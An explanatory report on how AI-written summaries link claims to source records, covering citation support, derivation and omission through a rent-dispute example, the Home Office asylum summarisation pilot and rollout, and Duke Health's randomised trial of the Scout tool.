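# Linking AI-written summaries to their source records so that human reviewers can check them

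## What a link from a summary to its records has to do

Hospitals, courts and government offices now use artificial intelligence to summarise the documents behind a decision, such as interview transcripts, patient charts and case files. The *reviewer*, who must check the summary or make a decision based on it, seldom has time to read all of those documents. A *record link* is a pointer that software can open, leading from a statement in the summary to a source document or data entry, or to a place within one. Working links let a reviewer check the most important statements without reading the whole file. How much that check proves depends on the link, because a link can succeed in one respect and fail in another.

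### A rent dispute in three records

To illustrate the differences, suppose Ms Doyle rents a flat from Mr Harker and paid half her rent for February. A tribunal officer must decide whether she owes the other half. The answer depends on when Mr Harker learned that the boiler had broken down. The file holds three *records*, the source documents or data entries that the summary is about.

| Record | Content |
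|---|---|
| 1. Note of a phone call, 4 March | Ms Doyle rang. Boiler broke down on 10 January. She told Mr Harker that week. Kept back half of February's rent because of it. Two children in the flat. |
| 2. Letter from Mr Harker, 11 March | The rent is £900 a month and Ms Doyle paid only £450 for February. I first heard of a fault on 3 March. An engineer repaired it on 6 March. |
| 3. Payment ledger | 1 January: due £900, received £900. 1 February: due £900, received £450. 1 March: due £900, received £900. |

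An AI system produces a summary of five *claims*, a claim being one statement that can be true or false on its own.

| Claim | Link |
|---|---|
| 1. The rent is £900 a month. | Record 3, amounts due |
| 2. Ms Doyle paid £450 for February. | Record 3, line for 1 February |
| 3. Ms Doyle says she told Mr Harker in January that the boiler had broken down. | Record 1, third sentence |
| 4. Mr Harker accepts that the boiler was out of order from 10 January. | Record 7 |
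| 5. Two children live in the flat. | None |

The first three links are *passage links*, which open the exact sentence or data value, whereas a record link would open only the document. The file gives no good reason to favour Ms Doyle's side on the one point that decides the case, but the summary would push the officer towards it, even though it looks well sourced at a glance.

### How the summary gets written

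The system that writes such a summary is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It writes by repeating this prediction, adding each new word to the text it uses to predict the next. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), the output is the combination of words that the model predicts to be most likely, which is not necessarily the most accurate answer. As a result, the typical error is what *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes as a plausible falsehood.

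A model's training will not have included Ms Doyle's file, so somebody has to put the records into its prompt, the text it responds to. When there are too many records to put in, software has to choose among them, which is called retrieval. *AI Insights*, a UK government guide last updated in December 2025, sets out the usual steps. Software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's request in the same way, finds the chunks with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt. These steps don't change the model. Three short records can go in whole, but if the search misses a passage in a long patient chart, the model may never receive it.

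Retrieval makes fabrication less common but doesn't eliminate it. *AI Insights* acknowledges that a model may still fabricate details to produce a coherent answer if the retrieved material is incomplete or contradictory. The analysis in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also applies to models that search. A model can fabricate references too. Unless separate software attaches or checks them, the model generates a reference such as "record 3" by the same word-by-word prediction as the sentences around it.

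### Resolving and supporting

Claim 4 fails because its link names record 7, and the file ends at record 3. A link *resolves* when it leads to the record it names. A link that doesn't resolve is the easiest failure to catch, since software needs only one lookup in a list of the file's record numbers. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, also count references to non-existent documents among the errors that are relatively easy to spot.

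That assumes someone has built the lookup. A reference that the system can neither match to a record it holds nor check is a *decorative citation*. Without the lookup, the correct "record 3" and the invented "record 7" are both decorative, and the officer can tell them apart only by going through the file by hand.

Suppose the officer assumes the 7 is a typo and links claim 4 to Mr Harker's letter instead. The link resolves, but it still fails because Mr Harker doesn't accept the January date anywhere in the letter. A linked passage *supports* a claim if, read in context, it shows that the claim is true. The standard test, from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), is to put "According to" and the source in front of the claim and ask whether an ordinary listener would agree. "According to his letter, Mr Harker accepts that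 the boiler was out of order from 10 January" fails this test. A link to the phone note would also fail. The note includes the date, but it contains Ms Doyle's account and no concession from her landlord.

A few words can determine whether a record supports a claim. The phone note supports claim 3 because the claim begins "Ms Doyle says". Without those words the link would fail, because a note of what a caller told a clerk in March cannot establish what she told her landlord in January. Claims that require reasoning are harder to judge. "Ms Doyle owes £450 on the ledger" appears nowhere in the file, but a reader can work it out with one subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues discuss a similar case, which they class as hard, where a reader must add the running times of three films and also know that the three make up one trilogy. Each office probably has to decide for itself how many such steps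 a reviewer should allow.

A record can also support a false claim, because the record itself may be wrong. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source and the factual truth of the statement to other measures. If a clerk typed £450 into the ledger for a payment of £540, claim 2 passes the test but is wrong. Conversely, claim 5 agrees with the phone note, but the reviewer has nothing to open.

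Harada (2026), in *Detecting Citation Veneer in Guideline-Grounded Clinical and Public Health Large Language Model*, proposes scoring correctness and support separately, so that a true but unsupported claim gets a different score from a false but well-cited one. Harada uses "citation veneer" for output that looks well sourced but is incorrect, incomplete or unsupported. "Decorative citation" instead describes what the system cannot check, and the claim beside such a citation may be accurate.

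### Where the claim came from

The link on claim 1 resolves, and the ledger supports the figure. But Mr Harker's letter also gives the rent. If the model took £900 from the letter, and the ledger reference was added afterwards because the number matched, then the link lacks *derivation*, because the system did not draw the claim from the linked passage. The summary would look the same whether the figure came from the letter or the ledger.

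Wallat and colleagues call this property citation faithfulness and give it three conditions. The cited document must be among those the system retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document containing that fact. The answer and citation would be the same whether the model used the document or produced "Berlin" from its training and then attached a passage that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation.

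Inspection can't show whether claim 1 came from the ledger, so somebody has to change the ledger and see what happens. They could replace £900 with £850 throughout and run the summary again. If the new summary still has £900 in claim 1 and still links it to the ledger, the ledger was not the source.

In a related experiment, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from a model's cited answers, added them to other documents and asked the same questions again. The model was Command R+, which Cohere had trained to give answers with sources. It cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, and in 57% when the search had returned the document but the first answer had not cited it.

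Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. Citations moved to the text with the planted words for between 9% and 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set drawn from other web pages. These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier study's 57%, because Khan and Bhuyan used a different model and scored every answer, while the earlier study counted only answers in which the original statement reappeared.

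Both experiments have limits. A citation that moves has followed the wording, which is itself a problem, but the move doesn't show where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text leaves the model's inner workings otherwise unchanged. Both studies also used general-knowledge questions, which a model can often answer from training, whereas no model learned about Ms Doyle's February payment in training. When an answer about a case file didn't come from the cited record, it more likely came from another record in the same file, and neither experiment measured how often that happens.

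Even when the ledger supports the figure, derivation matters to an officer who opens a few links and trusts the rest. That officer assumes the system takes its figures from the ledger, when it may be taking them from a letter by a party to the dispute. Derivation matters little to an officer who opens every link, because when the letter and the ledger disagree, the ledger link will fail the support test and the officer will see it.

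### What no link can point to

The case depends on Mr Harker's written statement that he first heard of a fault on 3 March, but the summary leaves it out. Claim 3 is true, its link resolves, the note supports it, and we can assume the system drew it from the note. Yet the claim still suggests to the officer that nobody disputes Ms Doyle's account. This is an *omission*, which is something important in the records that the summary leaves out, so no link can point to it.

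Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omitted fact leaves no text in the summary to inspect. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) look for omissions by judging whether each source sentence belongs in the summary and whether its content appears there. The second judgement resembles the support test in reverse. The first requires a view of what matters, so they trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences clinicians had thought worth including. A tribunal would need its own past summaries to train such a model, which would reproduce whatever habits of selection those summaries reflected.

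Karkehabadi and colleagues avoid the first judgement by having a person name the fact in advance. Their software alters that fact in the source (3 March might become 13 January) and measures how much the model's probability for the existing summary drops. The drop should be larger if the summary contains the fact. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 across four models, but only about 0.6 after an adjustment for harmless rewording. Even a perfect version would not have helped the tribunal officer, who would have needed to know about the denial already to ask about it.

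Clinical evidence suggests that AI summaries leave information out more often than they get it wrong. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' comments on 147 AI summaries and found 46 mentions of missing information and 5 of invented or erroneous information. Their tool used a model from March 2023 whose input limit sometimes forced it to leave out whole notes, so the ratio may be different for newer tools. Newer models still omit information, however. Lin and colleagues had a 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarise 25 admissions. Among the possible omissions flagged by a detector, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful ones per summary.

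A reviewer can get one clue to what a summary left out by looking for records that no working link leads to. Mr Harker's letter is the only such record of the three in the file, so an officer who noticed this would have a reason to read it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*. Their display maps the source documents and places each summary sentence near the documents that contribute to it, so that a cluster of documents with no sentence nearby stands out. The clue is rough, because if claim 1 had linked to the letter for the £900, the letter would have looked used even though the summary still left out the denial.

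### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually grade links with two fractions, citation recall and citation precision. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined both for search engines that answer in prose. *Citation recall* is the share of claims supported by their links. *Citation precision* is the share of links that support their claim. The rent summary has five claims and four links, and three of the links support their claims. Recall is therefore 3 out of 5, or 60%, and precision is 3 out of 4, or 75%.

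Raising recall can lower precision. Attaching all three records to every claim raises recall to 80%, because claim 5 is now linked to the phone note, which supports it. But precision drops to 40%, because only 6 of the 15 links support the claim they sit beside. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is 67% for the original summary and 53% for the one with the added links.

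When a claim has several links, recall is scored for all of them together and precision for each one separately, but a link can still count as good if it proves the claim only in combination with others. For example, "Ms Doyle paid in full for January and half for February" might have two links, one to the ledger line for each month. Neither line proves the whole claim, but together they do, so both links count as good.

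Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, assigned the judging to an *automated checker*, which is software, usually a second language model, that decides whether a record supports a claim. The measures remain in use, but papers differ in how much support they require. Under the instructions in *MedCite* (2025), a statement has full support only if the sources cover all its key terms and concepts. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), the standard in the automated checker's instructions is "most information". Recall figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even if both are 75%.

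Neither recall nor precision measures omissions. Deleting claims 3, 4 and 5 from the rent summary would leave two claims with good links, so recall and precision would both be 100%, but the summary would no longer mention the boiler. Gao and colleagues tested a similar shortcut on their own benchmark by returning the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and citing that result. The citation scores were almost perfect, but coverage was poor. To address this, they scored correctness separately by comparing the output with answers prepared beforehand, which a tribunal officer with a new file doesn't have.

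### Before the decision and after it

A link serves two purposes. The first is to let reviewers check the summary before a decision, when speed matters a lot. Gao and colleagues cut their sources into 100-word passages partly because people can verify those more easily than whole web pages, and a link to one ledger line is likewise easier to check than a link to the whole ledger. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary requires more of judges, who "must always read the underlying documents". That is plainly right for three records, which take a minute to read, but with a thousand pages most reviewers will in practice look where the links point, making them even less likely to notice anything the summary omits.

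The second purpose of a link is to let people contest a decision afterwards, which has different requirements. If the officer rules for Ms Doyle because Mr Harker accepted the January date, Mr Harker needs to be able to find the claim behind that finding and the record behind the claim, perhaps months later. The link must still open the record as it stood when the officer read it. If a clerk has since entered a late payment of £450 against February and the link opens the updated record, claim 2 will look false to anyone who checks it in April, although it was accurate at the time of the decision.

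Derivation matters more at this stage too, because a person who gets a mistake in the ledger corrected and asks for a new summary will see no change if the figure came from the letter. No link will help Mr Harker with the denial. He would need a list of what the system was given when it wrote the summary, to show that his letter was in the file and that its second sentence never reached the officer.

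## Asylum interview summaries without transcript references

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, interviews people who apply for asylum about the persecution they fled, and a caseworker decides each case. An interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. In April 2026 the Home Office gave caseworkers a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS), which passes the transcript to a large language model and returns a short summary. The version that the Home Office piloted in 2024 produced summaries without record links, so the reviewer had nothing to open for any claim, as with claim 5 in the rent summary.

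A second tool, Asylum Policy Search (APS), answers caseworkers' questions from the Home Office's policy documents and does give references. Both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by Open Rights Group. The group, a British digital rights organisation, wants the Home Office to suspend them.

### The 2024 pilot

Most public evidence about the summaries comes from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The pilot ran in two decision-making units, which the Home Office chose because they were available. For eight weeks in May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers received summaries and a comparison group of 15 worked without them. In a second eight-week phase, in September and October, 45 caseworkers received summaries and 15 did not. Participants logged their own cases, 334 in the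 test group and 95 in the comparison group.

Technical specialists reviewed every summary for accuracy before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for errors or missing information, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. The pilot's other results therefore cover only summaries that the specialists had approved.

On average, the test group reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than the comparison group, a saving of 32%. The Home Office does not report how long the specialists spent on their checks, so the overall time saving may be smaller.

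The opinion figures come from far fewer people, the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey after the first phase. Six answered after the second phase, but the Home Office left their responses out. In the first survey, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% would have continued using the tool, but only 42% felt that it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If all 26 caseworkers answered each question, the 42% is 11 people and the 23% is six, and one different answer would change any of these figures by almost four percentage points.

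### Why the summaries had no references

Some caseworkers told the evaluators that the summary didn't show where to find its information in the transcript. The Home Office says the designers left transcript references out of the pilot to reduce technical complexity, and that it could revisit the choice.

It doesn't explain what the complexity was. Asking the model to write a page number beside each claim would have been easy, but caseworkers couldn't have relied on the numbers without software to check them. Linking claims to passages takes more work because the system has to record where each answer sits in the transcript, attach the right location to each claim, and confirm that the location exists before the caseworker sees the summary. It was reasonable to leave this out of a small trial of whether summaries help at all.

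Some of the 11 interviewees said they saved little time because the summary gave no source references. They may have been the caseworkers who tried to check it. Suppose a summary states that a claimant's brother was arrested in 2019, and the caseworker doubts the date. The caseworker would have to search the transcript until they found the date, and would have to read all of it if the model had invented the date. If the summary linked the claim to a passage, the caseworker could open that one answer and see whether it contained the date.

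On this reading, the time savings went mainly to people who relied on the summary without checking it. This is a guess, because the Home Office doesn't report how many interviewees made the complaint or how they worked. Testing it would require a tool that links every claim to its source, like the hospital system in the next section.

### The tool that did give references

The closest comparison is the policy-search tool, which has a chat interface and draws on Home Office notes about conditions and policy in claimants' countries. The Home Office piloted it in two different units between October and December 2024.

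| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| References to the source | No | Yes |
| Caseworkers in the test group | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers in the comparison group | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Logged cases, test and comparison | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Enough information | 42% of respondents: right amount | 82% of queries: sufficient information and references |
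| Confidence in accuracy | 23% not fully confident | 79% confident, 5% not confident |
| Would continue using it | 65% | 54% |

The 42% and 82% figures aren't directly comparable, though the gap seems to favour references, because one counts people and the other counts queries. A caseworker who gets a thin answer from a chat tool can also ask again, while a summary is fixed. The time savings aren't comparable either, because the search tool saves time finding a document, while the summary saves time reading one the caseworker already has.

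Other results don't show an advantage for references. Respondents were less keen to keep the search tool than the summaries. Confidence in accuracy was about the same for both, if we assume that the 77% who didn't report a doubt about the summaries were confident in them. To isolate the effect of references, the Home Office would have had to give some caseworkers linked summaries and others unlinked summaries of the same kind of transcript.

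The search tool reached all units by July 2025. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office's work, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) that the tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". In the inspectorate's survey in summer 2025, 95 of 252 caseworkers had used the search tool and only 6 had used the summaries. Among those who rated the AI tools they had used, 52% agreed that the tools were accurate and relevant, and 40% that they helped productivity. These ratings cover other AI tools too, which 38 respondents had used. Inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews.

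### The Home Office's case

The Home Office's main defence is that no decision depends on a summary. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written parliamentary answer by the minister then responsible, states that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding. Quality checks on decisions also cover whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of the claim. If the rule works, a caseworker who starts from a wrong summary will find the correct account in the transcript, so references are more a convenience than a safeguard.

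The pilot offers some support for this. The Home Office had a sample of decisions from both groups reviewed, and a similar proportion passed in each group. None of the reasons for failing a decision related to the tool. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the groups, and none of the decision-makers interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decision. Norris adds that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce reviewed and agreed the evaluation methods.

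Critics doubt that the rule is enough. In Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove argues that a human decision is still at risk if the human relies on inaccurate information in a summary. People may not notice such an influence, so experiments on over-reliance (covered in a later section) are better evidence than the interviewees' denials. The pilot's own figures allow two more direct tests of the defence.

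### What the 23 minutes replaced

If the 23 minutes saved is 32% of the usual time, caseworkers spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript without a summary and about 49 minutes with one. They saved this time on the transcript, which the rule requires them to read in full. Reading a 50-page transcript in 72 minutes allows about 86 seconds a page. At that pace, a caseworker would reach page 34 in 49 minutes.

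In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) concludes that the summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the record. That may be right, but the arithmetic doesn't prove it, because the 72 minutes may include more than one reading. The Home Office says the tool is meant to familiarise or refamiliarise caseworkers with a case, and users called the summary a refresher. In the inspectorate's survey, 73% of caseworkers always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the person who decides the claim also conducted the interview and so has already heard every answer. A summary could spare that person a second skim weeks later and still leave time for one full reading. It could also help them read faster, because they would already know the outline of the story.

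Caseworkers may instead have read closely the parts of the transcript that the summary covered and skimmed the rest. They would then have saved time by skimming the pages where an omitted fact is likely to be. If a claimant mentions a second arrest on page 41 and the summary leaves it out, a caseworker who skims that page could miss the arrest and still truthfully report having been through the whole transcript.

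The Home Office's logs recorded cases and times but not what people read, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The minutes are also self-reported. A useful test would be to count how often decision letters written with and without the tool mention facts that are in the transcript but not in the summary. If caseworkers with summaries mentioned these facts less often, they would have been using the summary in place of the transcript.

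Caseworkers' working conditions make the less reassuring explanation more plausible. In the inspectorate's survey, 84% of caseworkers thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Caseworkers under that pressure are unlikely to use the 23 minutes they save to read more closely.

### What "no change in quality" could detect

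The finding that decision quality didn't change is less reassuring because quality was probably poor to begin with. The reviewers used Calibre, the Home Office's system for scoring casework, which gives each decision one of five scores. The top two, for decisions with only minor errors, count as satisfactory. Tuckett reports that between April 2024 and March 2025, a period that includes both phases of the pilot, only 51% of sampled decisions were satisfactory. Another 42% were unsatisfactory but had the correct outcome, and 7% were unsatisfactory and had the wrong outcome. These figures cover many units, so the two pilot units may have done better or worse.

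The pilot was also too small to detect a moderate effect. Even if reviewers had scored all 429 logged cases and found about half satisfactory, the difference between the groups would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. They scored only a sample, whose size the Home Office doesn't give, so the real margin was wider. Wrong outcomes would have been even harder to compare, because at a rate of 7% the whole comparison group would have contained only six or seven.

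A reviewer who found a mistake also wouldn't necessarily have known that the summary caused it. If a caseworker overlooks the arrest on page 41, a reviewer can tell from the decision letter that the arrest is missing, but not whether the caseworker skimmed the page because of the summary or missed it for some other reason. The absence of tool-related failures is strong evidence only if reviewers compared each decision with both the summary and the transcript, and the Home Office doesn't report that they did.

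The pilot's most important limit is that it could not show what happens when a caseworker receives a bad summary, which is the situation the duty to read everything is meant to cover. Specialists had already removed the 9% of summaries they judged inaccurate or incomplete, so the comparison measured only decisions that caseworkers made with approved summaries.

### Checks since the rollout

The tool went live at the end of April 2026. The exact date is unclear, because Norris described the tool as operational in one answer on 28 April and as not yet operational in another the same day. The first answer responded to a question about how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris pointed to the duty to read the evidence, the existing quality checks and a feedback process still in preparation. He did not mention any check of each summary before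 use, although the pilot had included one.

Specialists have since checked a sample of 203 summaries, and Illingworth reports the results from a freedom-of-information disclosure. Of these, 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. Illingworth writes that any summary that fails or is flagged goes to a second review, so some of the 19 may have been flagged without failing. But the second review covered only 56 summaries, eight fewer than the 45 failures and the 19 others combined. No published explanation settles whether those eight were still waiting for a second review or the categories overlap in some way.

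In the second review, 30 of the 56 failed. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' comparison of two live failure rates, 22% and 15%, with the pilot's 9%. Out of 203 summaries, 45 failed initially (22%) and 30 failed at the second stage (15%). If the second review is the final verdict, 15% is the fairer figure. For a random sample of this size, its margin of error is about five points, so the true rate may be only slightly above the pilot's.

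The pilot and the live checks also apply different standards, which probably makes the live figure look better than it should. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The live marking form has five criteria, and Illingworth quotes the Home Office's rule that a summary fails if it is not useful for orientation in the case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. A specialist might still judge a summary useless for orientation if the omission is bad enough, but a readable, accurate summary that leaves out a claimant's second arrest could pass.

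The form lets a specialist who has read the transcript record an omission without failing the summary. This is a strange choice, because few other people can catch such omissions.

Critics also object to the size of the sample. Open Rights Group puts it at 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Illingworth reaches a similar percentage by estimating the total at about 70,000, which is four times an average of 17,515 cases a month. That total is probably too high. According to Tuckett, about 58,500 cases were awaiting an initial decision in October 2025, so the monthly average may count the same case several times. A random sample of 203 measures the failure rate about equally well whether the total is 70,000 or 10,000. The greater concern is that most summaries now reach caseworkers without the check that every summary received in the pilot. If the failure rate holds for all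 of them, about 15% would fail both reviews.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. That is probably weak evidence about accuracy, because a caseworker would have to compare the summary with the transcript to notice an omission. In the answer, Norris says caseworkers must read the transcript but doesn't mention comparing the two.

### Claimants and the inspectorate

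Claimants are best placed to notice an omission because they know what they said. Illingworth points out that they can correct their interview record but cannot see the summary. The Home Office also doesn't specifically tell them that it has used AI. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the safeguards against inaccurate information entering decisions. In its October report, Open Rights Group adds that denying applicants the chance to correct a summary of their personal data may breach UK data protection law.

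The organisation also questions whether the tools save time overall. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the organisation found average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. These figures don't show that the tool slowed the process, since staffing and the number of waiting cases also affect output. But a longer wait makes the refresher argument less reassuring, because a caseworker who remembers less of the interview has to rely more on the summary.

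Public sources don't show whether the live tool now links to the transcript. In 2025 the Home Office recommended addressing the limitations found in the pilot before a full rollout, and users had reported missing references as one of them. Illingworth writes that a caseworker could not trace an error, but bases this on the pilot evaluation, so it doesn't show how the 2026 version works. In April Norris described the output as a "concise summary document" and didn't mention references. In October a Home Office spokesperson said the tools help caseworkers in "navigating interview records", which could mean links or just summaries. Links are probably still missing, because the Home Office would have had good reason to mention them in its defence if it had added them.

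An inspection could settle this. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the inspectorate is choosing its topics for 2027 and has asked Open Rights Group for more information, but won't confirm which topics it is considering. The inspectorate gathered the evidence for its last inspection of asylum casework before the summaries were in use. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations of both tools, but the model behind them may soon change. Bot Mutiny says the model is GPT-4 and reports that OpenAI will retire it in January 2027, while Open Rights Group says the model is GPT-4o. If the Home Office has to switch models, it will need to measure the failure rate again.

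## A hospital trial of summaries that cite the patient record

Duke Health, a group of hospitals in North Carolina, has built Scout, the kind of tool that the Home Office's pilot lacked. Scout searches one patient's electronic record and writes an answer in which each claim links to its source. Gao, Balu and colleagues report in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (2026) that clinicians finished their tasks 38% faster with the tool and that their work was no worse. The trial doesn't show how much of the time saved, if any, was due to the links.

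### From question to evidence card

Suppose a kidney specialist wants to know whether a patient's potassium rose after she started spironolactone, a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium. The specialist opens Scout from the patient's chart, chooses how far back to search and types the question.

A language model called the orchestrator reads the question and plans the work. It could pass a simple question about the notes straight to a program that searches notes, but this question takes two steps, because Scout must find the date the patient started the drug before it can select the relevant potassium results. The orchestrator therefore calls subagents, smaller AI programs that each handle one kind of data. One finds the medication order, and another picks out the lab results from the weeks around the start date. If the plan includes the notes, a third looks for relevant passages,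 such as a remark that the patient had stopped taking the tablets.

The links begin at this stage. Each item in the record has a unique ID, and according to the technical appendix, every subagent keeps the IDs of the items it opens and passes them through to the final answer. If the answer includes the claim that potassium rose from 4.4 to 5.6 in three weeks, the specialist can click the citation beside it to open an *evidence card* showing the lab result. For a claim from a note, the card shows the passage that Scout used, so these are passage links.

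Carrying the IDs through from the search makes an invented record unlikely, because software can check each citation against the list of items Scout opened. The cited record may still not support the claim, since a model writes the final sentences and could misread a note. It's also uncertain whether each claim was derived from the record cited for it. Gao and colleagues describe the cards as showing which information went into the answer, and the IDs do show that Scout retrieved the passage before it wrote, but the appendix doesn't explain how the system pairs each claim with an ID. If the model chooses the pairing as it writes, it could take the potassium value from a doctor's note and cite the lab result, as might have happened with the £900 in the rent summary.

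### Twenty clinicians and seventy charts

For the trial, seven senior physicians from seven specialties each designed a task and chose ten patient charts that they knew. The cancer task, for instance, was to prepare a patient's case for a tumour board, a meeting where specialists discuss treatment. The document had to cover the stage of the cancer and the dates of earlier treatments, among other things.

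The 20 participants routinely did similar work but didn't know the patients. Seven were attending physicians, three were trainees, three were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, and seven were nurses or other clinical staff. Each completed their specialty's task for all ten charts, for a total of 200 cases.

In this *crossover* design, each participant worked on five charts with Scout and five with only the ordinary record system, so fast workers contributed to both averages. The order of the two methods was random. Everyone in a specialty had the same ten charts in the same order, so the researchers could adjust for differences in chart difficulty. When using Scout, participants were supposed to verify their work, either in Scout or in the ordinary system.

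The physician who had designed each task then scored the finished documents without knowing who had produced them or whether that person had used Scout. The researchers removed names, shuffled the documents and put them all into one format so that the layout wouldn't reveal either.

### Minutes and workload

The geometric mean time per case fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, a reduction of 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31.1% to 43.5%). A few very long cases distort a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. Participants knew which tool they were using and timed themselves with a stopwatch, so the figures depend on their care and honesty.

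They were timed while they typed the prompt, waited for Scout and checked the result. They were to stop the clock only when they would be comfortable having the work reviewed for further action. This makes the time saving more convincing than the Home Office's 23-minute saving, which didn't count the time specialists spent checking.

However, the participants decided how much checking to do, and they can't have done much. An audit covered in a later section split five of Scout's outputs into 187 claims, or about 37 each. Checking 37 claims in six minutes would leave less than ten seconds for each, even if writing the prompt and waiting for the answer took no time. Most participants probably checked the claims that seemed important or doubtful and accepted the rest.

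After each case, participants also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about workload. The overall score, an average of five ratings from 0 to 100, fell from 32.81 to 24.07. Most of the improvement came from effort and mental demand, which fell by 18 and 17 points. Frustration didn't change significantly.

Duke, which is licensing Scout to other health systems, has advertised a larger effect. The *DIHI Impact Report* (2026), from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built the tool and ran the trial, gives a 40% reduction in cognitive load. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Duke Health's answer to EHR information overload*, Duke's chief digital officer, Jeffrey Ferranti, says the reduction was 40% to 50%. The overall score in the trial fell by only 27%. Duke's figures fit the ratings for effort and mental demand, which fell by 43% and 44%, but not the other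 three ratings, one of which got worse.

### How the trial tested quality

The Home Office's pilot was too small to rule out a moderate loss of quality. Gao and colleagues used a stricter test called *non-inferiority*. Researchers first set a margin, which is the largest loss of quality they would tolerate. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference in quality between the two ways of working, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The tool passes only if the worst value in that range is a smaller loss than the margin. Small or noisy studies produce wide intervals, so the tool is more likely to fail when there is too little data.

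The margin here was half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. For accuracy, a score of 8 means the document has no clinically significant errors, while a 7 allows one error of moderate importance, such as naming the wrong side of the body.

| Measure | Ordinary system only | With Scout | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.08 | 8.28 | +0.20 | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Completeness | 7.39 | 8.23 | +0.84 | +0.44 to +1.24 |
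| Relevance | 8.50 | 8.55 | +0.05 | −0.33 to +0.43 |

All three measures pass. Relevance came closest to failing, but its lowest plausible value, −0.33, is better than −0.5. The interval for completeness is entirely above zero, so Scout probably made the documents more complete, although the researchers hadn't planned to test for an improvement.

The completeness result is the most encouraging for summaries, because links can't show reviewers what a summary left out. The evaluators could measure completeness because they had a list of what each document should contain and already knew the patients.

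These averages could still hide rare but serious errors. Suppose Scout made no difference in 24 cases out of 25, but in the other case an error lowered the accuracy score from 8 to 3, a score the scoring guide describes as misleading and potentially harmful. The average would fall by 0.2 points, which is at the edge of the accuracy interval and well within the margin. A hospital would probably not accept one such document in 25, so passing the test doesn't establish that Scout is safe.

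The intervals may also be too narrow. The statistical model allowed some participants to be better than others, but assumed that Scout changed everyone's scores by the same amount. If Scout helps some clinicians and hinders others, results from 20 people are a weaker guide to clinicians in general. The relevance result would fail the test if its interval were about 45% wider.

Each evaluator scored cases they had designed themselves, because the researchers wanted someone who knew the specialty and the patients. The blinding makes this less of a problem, since an evaluator's personal idea of a good answer would apply to both sets of documents. But each case had only one evaluator, so there is no way to tell whether another physician would have agreed with the scores. An evaluator might also have recognised a language model's phrasing despite the standard format.

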